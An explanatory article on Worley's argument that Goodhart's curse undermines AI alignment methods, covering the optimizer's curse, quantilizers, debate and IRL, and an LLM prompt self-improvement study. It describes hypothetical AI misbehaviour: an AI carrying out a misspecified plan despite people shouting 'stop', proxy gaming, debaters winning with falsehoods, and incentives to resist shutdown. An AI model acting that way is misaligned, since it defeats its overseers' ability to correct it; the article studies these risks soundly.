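# Worley's argument that Goodhart's curse limits AI alignment

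## What is Goodhart's curse?

Gordon Seidoh Worley, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), published *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* on the forum LessWrong on 19 August 2019. Worley argues that most existing proposals for aligning AI with human values will probably fail under enough optimization pressure, because they optimize something observable that is not quite the same as those values. This failure is called Goodhart's curse, a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, coined for the combination of Goodhart's law, from monetary economics, and the optimizer's curse, from decision analysis.

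### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in a 1975 paper on British monetary management. As quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), the law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". For example, a central bank might notice that a measure of the money supply moves with inflation, start controlling that measure, and find that the two no longer move together.

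Most people know Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, attributes this wording to a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities. This version is much broader than Goodhart's original, and Manheim and Garrabrant remark that the term may have been stretched so far that its meaning is unclear.

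One of Worley's examples is a bounty on rats. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid about a cent for every rat tail, assuming each tail came from a dead rat. Rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go so they could breed and supply more tails.

The story is better documented than most of its kind. In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* (2020), the historian Michael Vann told Ivan Franceschini that he had found about a hundred sheets of daily kill counts in the French colonial archives, with nothing in the file to explain them. The counts covered April to July 1902 and rose from a few hundred rats a day to a peak of more than 20,000. Vann spent several years piecing together the rest from memoirs, medical records and other archives. In *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018), he told Marc Jason Gilbert that after about three months officials noticed live rats without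 tails, then discovered rat farms in the suburbs and a trade in rats from elsewhere in northern Vietnam. The kill counts therefore come directly from records, but the account of the fraud is Vann's reconstruction, and it is impossible to tell from the counts what share of the tails came from farmed or released animals. Worley admits that his other story, about a Soviet factory that met its quota with useless nails, is apocryphal.

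The bounty also illustrates the three variables in the equation U = V + X. U is the proxy, the measurable quantity that somebody optimizes in place of what they want. In this case, it is the number of tails handed in. V is the true value, which nobody can observe directly, and here it is the number of rats removed from the city. X is the error, whatever its source. Once tails were worth money, the people of Hanoi found it easier to raise X than V.

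### The optimizer's curse

The optimizer's curse arises whenever someone estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate, even if nobody is gaming the measure. James Smith and Robert Winkler named it in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a *Management Science* paper on why decisions that looked good in the analysis so often disappoint. Andrew Gelman and two colleagues published a closely related result a year later, and Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the two groups were working independently.

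Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest case. Three options each have a true value of exactly 0, and the estimate of each has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, so V = 0 and U = X. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, since it would average 0 over many repetitions. But the decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate, which is below 0 only when all three estimates are, or one time in eight. The other seven times, the chosen option looks better than it is. Over all cases, the highest estimate averages 0.85, and since the true value is 0, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations.

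Adding options increases the expected disappointment, though by less each time. It is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four, 1.54 with ten and about two with thirty. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) quotes the figure for thirty options from a standard AI textbook.

It can seem odd that honest estimates yield a dishonest winner. The explanation is that "unbiased" describes an option picked without regard to its estimate. Picking by the estimate favors options whose noise happened to point upwards. Ben-Haim gives a short proof that holds for any true values and any unbiased noise. Let *w* be the option with the highest estimate and *t* the option with the highest true value. Then

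U(w) − V(w) ≥ U(w) − V(t) ≥ U(t) − V(t).

The left-hand step holds because no option has a higher true value than *t*, and the right-hand step holds because no option has a higher estimate than *w*. The true values alone determine which option is *t*, so the error of *t* averages zero over the noise. The error of *w* is never smaller than the error of *t*, so it averages zero or more.

Expected disappointment is close to its worst when the options have equal true values. When one option is clearly better than the rest, it usually wins on merit, without lucky noise in its estimate. Smith and Winkler simulated three options worth −Δ, 0 and +Δ, but a mistake in the simulation made the disappointment seem to shrink much too quickly as Δ grew. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) keeps the figure of 0.85 for equal values, raises the figure for a Δ of one standard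 deviation from 0.22 to 0.54, and gives 0.21 for a Δ of two.

Shared noise also weakens the effect. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the decision maker picks that one. If the errors always move together, the selected estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, so the bias disappears. Analysts who use the same wrong oil price for every drilling project make a shared error of this kind, which makes their estimates wrong but adds no selection bias.

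In Gelman's account, the forecast is too optimistic about the chosen option, but that option may still have been the best choice.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and to combine it with a prior, a probability distribution for what such options tend to be worth before anyone has studied them. In the simplest version the true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and the noise is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation n. Bayes' rule then replaces each estimate U with

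m + a(U − m), where a = s² / (s² + n²).

The factor a lies between 0 and 1, so the formula moves every estimate towards the prior mean, and moves it further when the noise is large compared with the real differences between options. In the equal-value example, s is 0, so a is 0, and both the estimates and the disappointment shrink to 0.

A less extreme case shows how the correction works. Suppose m is 0 and both s and n are 1. The highest of ten estimates then averages about 2.18, half of which is real value and half noise, so the winner's true value averages about 1.09. The factor a is one half, so the shrunken estimate also averages about 1.09. The two would match with other numbers too. The ordinary estimate is right on average for a given true value, but the decision maker doesn't know the true value and has only the estimates to choose by. Because the shrunken estimate is right on average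 given those estimates, using them to choose introduces no further bias.

The guarantee depends on getting s and n right. Suppose the noise in the same example has a standard deviation of 2, but the decision maker still believes it is 1. The highest of ten estimates now averages about 3.44. The decision maker halves it and expects 1.72, but the correct factor is one fifth and the option is worth about 0.69. Even after the correction, the option falls short of expectations by roughly one unit. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions needed for this remedy are supposed to come from.

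In some fields, analysts can correct their estimates using data instead of a prior. *Valuing Winners* (2026), an econometrics paper, compares several such corrections. One is cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to pick the winner and another to measure it. Cross-fitting did best when the options were similar, while resampling methods often had low error when the options differed moderately. Such methods need fresh measurements of the thing that matters, and nobody has those for V if V is what people truly value.

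### Yudkowsky's definition

Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, combines the two ideas. People have true values V, and they teach or train a powerful AI to use a utility function U (a numerical score for outcomes) that they hope matches V. The AI then looks for outcomes with very high U. Because U = V + X, where X is the error in U, an outcome can score highly through a high V or a high X, and a search for the top score favors both. Optimizing the proxy U therefore "seeks out upward divergence of U from V", even if U is an unbiased estimate of V in any ordinary region.

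Yudkowsky calls the optimization neutral, meaning that the AI does not aim for X as such. It lands on large errors because very high scores are unusually likely to contain them. This can happen even if the AI does not list its options one by one, because a method that improves a plan by taking small steps that raise U also follows any upward error in U. Yudkowsky expects the curse to grow worse as AI becomes more capable, since a wider search finds smaller loopholes.

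One natural reply is to have the AI treat U as a mere estimate and improve it as evidence comes in. Yudkowsky answers by adding a further quantity, T, the target that the designers formally specified. The error then splits in two:

X = (U − T) + (T − V).

Learning shrinks U − T, the AI's uncertainty or mistakes about its specified target, but not T − V, the designers' mistake in specifying that target. In Yudkowsky's illustration, designers define human values by reference to human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it pays attention when people object to its plans, because objections are evidence about T. Later it scans a brain, works out T exactly, and finds that, under the definition as written, it should give everyone heroin. By then it learns nothing new about T from people shouting "stop", so it carries on with the plan.

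The same worry applies to the Bayesian correction. If the prior or the assumed noise is badly wrong somewhere, a wide enough search will tend to find that place. According to Yudkowsky, a large search can still go well if the prior is good and the noise is known, if the estimates are very precise, if the options share most of the noise, or if the best option leads by more than the uncertainty.

Yudkowsky concedes that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions under which Goodhart's curse applies, and he offers two cases as clues.

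In the case credited to Scott Garrabrant, U and V follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, and only U is observable. If the correlation is 0.5, an option whose U is four standard deviations above average has a V about two standard deviations above average. Anyone who expected four will be disappointed, but the option is still very good, and choosing the highest U remains the best way to get a high V.

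The other case is an AI trained to produce smiles as a stand-in for happiness. The highest possible U comes from filling space with microscopic smiley faces, for which V is about zero. Yet an AI that maximized real happiness would also produce more smiles than usual, even if only a minute fraction (Yudkowsky suggests 10⁻³⁰) of the smiles that are possible. Yudkowsky tentatively concludes that the curse occurs when U has many peaks, one of them at the outcome people want, but the highest peak is somewhere else and has a low V. This is more a description of the smile case than a theorem, and it leaves open how common such cases are.

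### Noise and misspecification

The two cases contain different kinds of error. In Garrabrant's, X behaves as noise, which is random error that does not depend on what the optimizer does. In the smile case, X is misspecification, a systematic error that arises because the proxy leaves out most of what people want. A clerk in Hanoi who miscounted rat tails would have added noise, and careful recounting would have reduced it. Recounting would not have fixed the misspecification, which was paying for tails when the aim was fewer rats.

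Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways in which optimizing a proxy can go wrong into four variants:

- Regressional Goodhart: selecting for a high U also selects for a high X, as when U is V plus normal noise.
- Extremal Goodhart: selection pushes into extreme cases where the relation between U and V differs from the one seen in ordinary cases.
- Causal Goodhart: someone intervenes on the proxy or its causes and thereby breaks the link to V, as a teacher does by raising grades without teaching anything.
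- Adversarial Goodhart: other agents with goals of their own exploit the proxy, as the rat farmers did.

They consider the regressional variant the most basic, and unavoidable for any inexact measure. The extremal variant often arises when a model is accurate enough in the range where people built it but not outside it. For example, an analyst may fit a simple curve because more complicated terms hardly matter in the observed range, but selecting on that curve then leads to a range where those terms dominate. Better modeling could in principle prevent this error, unlike the regressional one.

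Worley treats Goodhart's curse and regressional Goodhart as the same thing. Yudkowsky's definition of the curse is broader because it includes mistakes in specifying the goal, and the microscopic smiley faces would count as extremal Goodhart in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme.

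## What does Worley argue, and which ways out does he consider?

In *Goodhart’s Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, Worley admits to some surprise that people keep working on methods that "clearly won't work", and suggests two reasons for it. They may expect AI to pass human ability slowly, which would give them many chances to notice a drift away from human values and correct it. Or they may never have met the argument in a forceful form, and Worley wrote the post for these readers. Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

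1. To align an AI with human values, people build it, check how well aligned it is so far, and update it to be more aligned.
2. The check observes something other than the values themselves, such as behavior or answers. It measures U, not V.
3. Choosing updates by the result of the check therefore favors a high X as well as a high V.
4. With enough optimization pressure the AI stops being aligned, and people may not notice because they are watching U.

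In Worley's view, any choice based on an observation sets this off, unless the chooser is indifferent between the options.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which Worley supports mainly with a story. At about 11 or 12, Worley tried to do everything efficiently, down to holding a cereal spoon, to have time for more in life. The cereal research saved perhaps a minute of a morning routine that lasted over an hour. The pursuit of efficiency also made enjoyable things feel like work, and Worley gave up after a couple of years. Worley could stop because Worley knew what the efficiency was for, whereas a state or an AI optimizing on other people's behalf might have carried on. The story illustrates well how a proxy can crowd out its purpose, but the error is misspecification (time per task leaves out effort and enjoyment) and has little to do with the optimizer's curse.

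### The four methods

Worley applies the argument to four proposals:

- Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL): an AI watches what people do and infers the goals that would best explain it. It observes behavior.
- Cooperative IRL: a person and an AI play a game in which both want the person's goals met but only the person knows them. The AI again observes behavior, though the person can now act in ways that teach it.
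- HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH": a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on down a tree. Developers would train an AI to answer as the tree would, and they observe its answers.
- Debate: two AIs argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. The judge observes the arguments.

In both kinds of IRL, the AI optimizes the values it has inferred, which may not be the values people have. Worley notes that the post borrows heavily from a paper then awaiting publication. That paper is almost certainly *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2018), since the two share whole sentences, including the account of the Hanoi rat bounty. The paper cites Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's theorem that an AI cannot work out people's values from their behavior without some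 prior assumptions about norms. For example, someone who buys cigarettes every day may value smoking, or may want to quit and keep failing. Both explanations fit the purchases, so watching more of them won't settle which is right.

In HCH and debate, a person does the selecting, by favoring the AI that seems to do what they want. If a debater can win with a persuasive falsehood, the judge rewards it for doing so. Worley is less sure about these two methods and says they might avoid the curse if people designed them carefully, but doubted anyone had yet done so. This caveat is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. A person still observes and chooses in both methods, so if some design of either could avoid the curse, choosing by observation is not enough on its own to make a method fail.

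### Correcting for the error

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates by shrinking them with Bayes' rule. Worley agrees that this works in principle, but objects that people often know too little about the underlying distributions. Without perfect information, Worley writes, the method "simply shifts the distortions" from the estimates to the corrections.

That is too strong as a general claim. In the earlier example, the decision maker thought the noise was half its real size, but the faulty correction still reduced the winning estimate's average overestimate from 2.75 to 1.03. A different mistake could have made things worse.

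Other writers share Worley's doubt. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* retracts its author's earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart, the form caused by noise. *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* considers an AI that holds a probability distribution over possible utility functions and maximizes the expected result. This adds little confidence, because the designers must then specify the uncertainty correctly instead of the goal.

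### Weaker optimization

The first of Worley's three ways out is to apply so little optimization pressure that the curse does not arise. Worley has in mind the quantilizer, proposed by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. It requires a distribution of actions that the designers trust, such as the actions a competent person might take in the same situation, but no probabilities for different versions of V. The quantilizer ranks these actions by U, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction.

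The guarantee follows from simple arithmetic. Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each surviving action by at most 1/q, so the quantilizer takes action a with a probability of no more than p(a)/q. If H(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution.

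With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks from the best 1% of actions and does at most 100 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. If one trusted action in a million is catastrophic, the risk rises to at most one in 10,000. If one in a thousand is catastrophic, the risk could be as high as one in ten, and at one in a hundred the bound reaches 100%, so it no longer limits the risk. These are worst cases, in which every catastrophic action scores in the top 1%.

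Worley doubts that such a system would be useful, because an AI that optimizes too little might do no better than choosing at random. A commenter replied that people can easily imagine mild optimization, and gave the example of someone who helps a friend write a post without trying as hard as they can, but who still doesn't type at random.

The arithmetic supports the commenter in ordinary cases. Suppose U and V follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, as in Garrabrant's example. The best 1% of actions by U average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on U, so they average 1.33 above it on V, compared with zero for a random pick. Taking the action with the highest U out of a million would give an average V about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the quantilizer gets more than half the benefit of a much harder search.

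Worley's complaint is stronger when the task requires something people almost never do. If one trusted action in a billion would lead to a cure for a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it at most one time in ten million. The inequality that limits rare harms also limits rare successes. Setting q to a billionth would make success possible, but would also let the expected harm grow a billionfold.

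In reply to the commenter, Worley wrote that mild optimization weakens the bias behind the optimizer's curse without removing it, and would not help unless it put "a finite bound on the amount of deviance in the limit of optimization pressure". Taylor's guarantee provides such a bound for a fixed q. If we replace harm in the inequality with the amount by which U exceeds V, counted as zero where it doesn't, the expected excess is at most 1/q times what it is under the trusted distribution. This holds no matter how capable the AI ranking the actions is. It fails only if "the limit of optimization pressure" means shrinking q towards zero, which quantilizers are designed to avoid.

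The trusted distribution is a weaker spot, because people have to judge its safety by observation. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in a million is catastrophic, they would need to see about three million harmless ones in a row. Repeated use also raises the risk. If three separate choices are harmless alone but catastrophic together, the factor of 100 applies three times, so the combination can be up to a million times as likely as under the trusted distribution. If the quantilizer chooses a whole plan at once, the factor stays at 100, but the designers then need a trusted distribution of whole plans.

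Worley also rejects a simpler form of restraint, settling for any option that looks better than neutral. This does leave some bias. If every option is really worth 0 and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, an agent that takes the first option with a positive estimate overrates it by 0.80 on average, almost as much as if it had picked the best of three. But this bias does not grow with the number of options, as the bias from picking the best does.

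*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) starts from premises close to Worley's but proposes a principled limit on the optimization of general-purpose AI. It argues that errors of approximation, estimation and optimization guarantee some deviation from the intended objective even if developers specify it perfectly, and that in practice they cannot.

### Optimizing the target directly

Another way out would be to optimize V itself. Worley doubts this is possible because people only have observations and "never the real thing itself".

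One commenter found this too dismissive and divided the problem in two. An AI's picture of the world will always be imperfect, but the commenter thought people could make it accurate enough not to cause misalignment. The second part is matching the goals people measure to the goals they really have, which the commenter called hard "but certainly not fundamentally impossible in the same way". This part corresponds roughly to Yudkowsky's T − V, the designers' mistake in specifying the target, and the commenter did not propose a method for it.

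Worley did not answer this comment, but wrote elsewhere in the thread that the curse is unavoidable because nobody has perfect information. The commenter could accept that and still disagree, since the objection only requires the remaining error to be small enough not to matter. Worley's argument requires the error to matter however small it is, so it depends on very strong optimization.

### Making the effect small enough

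The last way out is to leave the curse in place and use practical measures to make it negligible. Worley is "not excited" about this, given the risks, but concedes that it may be the best option available.

Another commenter argued that Goodhart's curse applies even to buying apples at the grocery store, where nobody expects a disaster, so showing that it applies to HCH is not enough reason to be pessimistic about HCH. The commenter could see why a superintelligent AI that maximized a noisy estimate of human wishes might cause a catastrophe. But some designs leave more room for correction than others, and the commenter wanted Worley to consider how much each one leaves.

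Worley answered that it depends on how much risk people will tolerate. A superintelligent version of HCH would optimize so hard that any deviation would become large enough to be a problem. Worley also expected a fast takeoff, in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for people to notice a deviation and step in.

This further premise does not follow from Goodhart's curse. The commenter who had defended direct optimization challenged it, arguing that there may be limits to how intelligent a given kind of system can become, so the first superhuman AI might level off "somewhere far short of infinite optimization power". If so, people would only have to do a good job of reducing the error, not eliminate it. Worley offered no new argument and deferred to those of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which had persuaded Worley that AI would improve itself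 past the point where people could control it. Someone who does not accept those arguments can agree with Worley's first three premises and still expect people to catch the problem in time. But even a slow takeoff would help only if people checked something besides the U that the AI was optimizing.

It is hard to test whether a growing error would lead to catastrophe. Kovarik (2024) examines the Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, the hypothesis that, roughly, pursuing almost any specified goal to the extreme would end in human extinction. Kovarik takes no position on whether it is true, but sets out conditions that a model would have to meet to be informative about it. Each condition seems to make the model much more complex, so a formal evaluation "might be exceedingly difficult". If so, neither a comparison with apples nor a general appeal to the limit of optimization can settle whether the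 hypothesis is true.

### Limited goals and several metrics

The commenters also suggested giving the AI less to optimize, such as a narrow task with few side effects. The task could be only answering questions, as an "oracle" does, or putting a strawberry on a plate without causing a catastrophe. The difficulty is then defining side effects, which designers also have to measure.

The same commenter doubted that human preferences form a single coherent ideal, and proposed that an AI act only when it finds a Pareto improvement across a varied set of metrics, meaning a change that raises at least one metric and lowers none. How much this helps depends on whether the metrics fail together. Suppose one bad plan in ten passes each of five metrics. If the metrics' errors are independent, one bad plan in 100,000 passes all five. If they tend to err on the same plans, the figure could be as high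 as one in ten. Even with independent errors, an AI that searches millions of bad plans would find some that pass, so the proposal works best with a limit on the search.

A commenter also asked whether people could build an AI without harmful instrumental incentives, which are reasons to do things, such as gathering resources or resisting shutdown, that help with almost any goal. Worley replied that conversations the day before had made this approach look more promising. The commenter later pointed to *Reframing Impact*, a series of posts on LessWrong, for the reasoning behind it.

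### The related paper and later versions

The paper that the post borrows from helps explain why Worley asks for so much certainty. Worley assumes there that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad human-level ability or more, will turn out either very well or catastrophically, with little in between. Trusting a method that fails would then be far worse than discarding one that would have worked, so researchers should prefer the second mistake. Near the end of the post, Worley similarly suspects that people may only be able to rule out dangerous solutions and then try something from the small space that remains. When the paper appeared in print in March 2020, Worley worried that IRL, cooperative IRL, HCH and debate all accept too much risk of trusting a method that fails.

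The paper goes further than the post in two ways. It claims that optimizing a measure "however weakly" makes people more likely to miss their target, while the post usually refers to sufficient pressure. It also uses Goodhart's curse to argue that researchers should assume AGI will be conscious. Assuming it will have no mind might seem safer, because methods that work on an AI's algorithms or behavior should work whether or not it is conscious, but Worley argues that the curse makes all those methods fail. People who adjust the algorithm select for the appearance of alignment, and an AI that infers values from behavior selects for how well its model fits. If the AGI is conscious, researchers could also influence it through its understanding of the world and its values. They would still have to judge from observation whether that influence had worked, so the second premise of the 2019 argument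 seems to apply to this approach too.

Worley published a version of the argument for control systems in 2022. In *Finding the Wisdom to Build Safe AI* (July 2024), Worley still argues that Goodhart effects are so robust that nobody can expect to train a superintelligent AI to stay safe, but now suggests that people would have a better chance with a "wise" AI that knows how to avoid optimization traps. Worley is unsure how to create one or exactly what wisdom is.

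Worley returns to the curse in *Fundamental Uncertainty* (Worley, 2026), a book about the limits of knowledge, and posted a draft of the relevant chapter in April 2024. In the draft, Worley argues that no measurement is certain to be free of error, and that under enough optimization pressure even the slightest mismatch with the real objective leads to the curse. The draft also illustrates the optimizer's curse with an overcooked egg and an overtightened screw, but these are examples of going past the best point, not of choosing among noisy estimates. Worley thought the AI of the time could not yet optimize hard enough to threaten human extinction, expected that superintelligent AI could, and did not know whether anyone could build it safely. *Fundamental Uncertainty: Alternate Framework and Pointwise Reduction*, a review of the book, takes the chapter to mean that a superintelligence could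 be subject to the curse unless it understands how fragile human values are.

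## Does measurement error lead to worse choices or only to disappointment?

In the comments on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, one reader accepted Goodhart's law but could not see why the optimizer's curse mattered for AI alignment. The reader argued that the option an AI picks may be worth less than the AI expected and still be the best one available. If people end up with "a mere Utopia when the AI expected a super duper Utopia", the AI has overrated its plan, but nobody is worse off for it. The reader cared only about which option the AI chose and how good it actually was.

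If the reader is right, a large part of Worley's argument fails. Selecting on U favors a high X, but when X is only noise, this would cause disappointment without any loss of alignment, and only misspecification would do real harm.

### The exchange in the comments

Worley answered that nobody can set the estimate aside, because U is the only way to check whether an option delivers what people want. Someone who chooses by U may therefore miss the best option. Worley expected this error to "compound over repeated choice", since each choice depends on the ones before it. People also want many things at once, and each choice may fall short on a different one. Worley thought this could leave fewer and fewer good outcomes within reach, perhaps until people were worse off than if they had never started.

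The reader thought Worley counted any plan that fell short of its estimate as a failure. The reader would instead set a target that people can exceed, such as having almost as much fun as is physically possible. An AI might rate some plans far above that target because it misjudges their consequences. The plan it picks would fall short of its rating but still have a good chance of beating the target. Worley took this as a proposal for milder optimization, but the reader replied that the AI would still choose its top-rated plan.

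The reader then imagined a "comparative AGI" that can predict which of two options is better by a given measure U, but cannot tell how good either one is. It makes mistakes, but it cannot be systematically disappointed because it does not predict how good an option will be. An ordinary AI with the same rankings would buy the same stocks and give the same advice. The reader would have no strong preference between the two, and would worry equally about giving either the wrong U.

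Worley conceded that without a measure there is no Goodhart's curse "on technical grounds", but still strongly suspected, without knowing of a proof, that something like the optimizer's curse occurs when an AI has only an ordering.

A second commenter disagreed that optimizing leaves people worse off than not optimizing. In the example from Muehlhauser's post, every option has the same true value, so the optimizer does as well as everyone else. If some options are better than others, the optimizer will be disappointed but still do better on average than someone who optimized less or not at all. The commenter was making some assumption about the errors but wasn't sure exactly what it was. The commenter also suspected that Goodhart's law caused the harm in Worley's examples.

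### What noise costs

We can check the second commenter's claim in a simple case. Suppose that V and X are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as in the earlier shrinkage example, where on average half of the winner's score was real value.

| Number of options | Winner's score (U) | Winner's true value (V) | Highest true value on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
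| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Disappointment, the gap between the second and third columns, grows as the search includes more options, but so does the value of the chosen option. The reader's target that people can exceed also makes sense here. If the target is a V of 1, a random option beats it 16% of the time. The best-scoring of 16 options beats it about 62% of the time, even though its true value is below its score about 94% of the time.

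Noise still makes choices worse, by the gap between the last two columns. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) proves a general version of this for an evaluator who accepts a fixed share of candidates, such as the top tenth by score. It shows that reducing the noise can never lower the share of accepted candidates who meet any given standard of true quality.

Noise that is independent of V, however large, cannot make such an evaluator do worse than chance, either. The higher a candidate's V, the more likely the candidate is to clear the cutoff, so the average V of those who clear it is at least the average of the whole group. The commenter's further claim, that optimizing harder beats optimizing less, needs a stronger assumption. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, people can optimize as hard as possible if an independent error is light-tailed, but should limit how hard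 they optimize if it is heavy-tailed.

In the two-normals case, Smith and Winkler's correction halves every estimate, so the same option still ranks first. *All I know is Goodhart* reaches a similar result for an agent that knows its proxy, U, is wrong but not in which direction. If every possible error is exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel when the agent calculates expected value, so it keeps maximizing U.

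A participant in a discussion on Rohin Shah's shortform, a running page of brief posts, concludes that in the standard setting the curse is a fair criticism of people who announce how much good their favorite option will do, but not of people who use such estimates to choose. *Valuing Winners* similarly separates overestimation in experiments from regret, the value someone loses by not picking the best option. It finds that the right correction depends on which of the two the decision maker wants to reduce.

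### When noise changes the choice

The reply in Shah's shortform is that the standard setting assumes equally good evidence about every option, but people often know much more about some options than others. The curse then distorts estimates of the poorly understood options most, and a correct Bayesian treatment shifts the choice towards options with stronger evidence.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example in which a raffle winner chooses a prize. One prize is a book with a true value of 10, which the winner estimates with noise of standard deviation 1. The others are widgets, each with a true value of 1 and noise of standard deviation 4. A single widget gets a higher estimate than the book only about 1.5% of the time. But the highest estimate among *n* widgets averages 1 plus 4 times the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws. With 50 widgets, that maximum is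 about 2.25, so the highest widget estimate averages about 10, the same as the book's, and the winner takes a widget a little under half the time. With 1,000 widgets, the highest estimate averages about 14, and the winner almost always takes a widget worth 1 instead of the book worth 10.

In this example, searching harder makes the real outcome worse, even though every estimate is unbiased and every error is normally distributed. So the second commenter's claim also requires the noise to be about equally large for all options.

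The correction, which made no difference in the earlier case, improves the choice here. Suppose the raffle winner expects prizes to be worth 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. A score of 10 shrinks to about 9.5 for the book but to 5.5 for a widget. Even a widget that scores 14 shrinks to 7.5, so the book still ranks higher. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) covers the case in which the decision maker has no such prior but knows how noisy each measurement is. Its algorithm adjusts each observed value by an offset that depends only on that option's noise, then picks the highest result. Turner's simpler lesson is that an agent who understands the problem would not rate an enormous number of plans and take the top one.

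The widget example also gives some support to Worley's suspicion about rankings. Suppose the comparative AI ranks prizes by hidden scores with this noise and reports only the order. It forms no expectations and is never disappointed, but with 1,000 widgets it will still nearly always make the bad choice of putting a widget first. The reader was right that an ordinary AI with the same rankings would do no better.

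Optimizing a proxy can also lead to bad choices without any noise. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, describes people who care equally about happiness and beauty but measure only happiness. They have limited resources and start with 3 units of each, for a total of 6. Maximizing happiness leaves them with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. An AI that could only rank outcomes by happiness would lead to the same result. The reader had already allowed for this by worrying that U could be wrong in both kinds of AI.

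### When the estimate itself matters

People also use estimates to decide whether to act at all, and an overestimate can lead them to act when they shouldn't, even if they rank the options correctly. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could raise expected employment above its level under random assignment. A common method, which uses a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under other assignments, still produced estimated gains of around 60%.

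Refugees in that simulation would be no worse off than under random assignment. But a government that believed the figure could pay for a useless system, or pass over a program with a smaller but real benefit. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers on such decisions in a decade of *Management Science*, and all but two relied on the same method. They also show that using separate data to choose a policy and to evaluate it does not always help, because the predictions can be biased as well as noisy.

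### Does the error compound?

Repeating a choice does not by itself turn disappointment into harm. Suppose someone makes ten separate choices, each among four options from the two-normals example, and the results add up. The estimated values of the chosen options total 14.6, but their actual values total 7.3. Both the disappointment and the benefit are ten times as large as for one choice. For Worley's prediction to come true, some of the choices must be worse than doing nothing.

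*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied a process in which that could happen. Small language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). In each round, a model saw its current instruction and four mistakes, and wrote up to four new versions. The system tested these on a small selection set of questions and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction. The score on the selection set is U. To estimate V, Hu and Tang measured accuracy on 600 questions that weren't used in the selection.

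They wrote down their hypotheses before the main runs, which covered four combinations of model and task with eight runs each. The final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the combination, when the selection set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

On TREC, the models improved a lot but still fell short of their scores. With 16 selection questions, the smaller model's accuracy rose by 13.7 points, even though its final score overstated its accuracy by 17.3 points. With 256 questions, the real gain was 24.2 points, so the extra noise in the small set also reduced the real gain. On GSM8K, the larger set did not clearly improve real gains.

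Hu and Tang also prove that a loop can steadily lower performance while appearing to improve it. Suppose every proposed change is equally harmful, and the system draws a fresh selection set each round. Noise will sometimes make a change look like an improvement, and the system will accept it. Performance then falls on average, even though every accepted change comes with a reported gain. The decline is faster with more proposals per round and slower with more selection questions.

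For example, suppose every rewrite lowers accuracy by 2 points, the model writes four per round, and each measured change has independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 points. The system accepts a harmful rewrite in 77% of rounds and loses about 1.5 points per round, or about 31 points over 20 rounds. With 16 times as many selection questions, the standard deviation drops to 1 point, and the system accepts a harmful rewrite in 9% of rounds and loses about 0.2 points per round.

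This comes close to what Worley described, and part of the condition was often met in practice. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites in the test runs improved on the current instruction. But the rewrites differed in quality, so selecting among them could still find some of the good ones. When Hu and Tang replayed single decisions, the average decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points with 16 fresh questions per decision and raised it by 0.50 points with 128.

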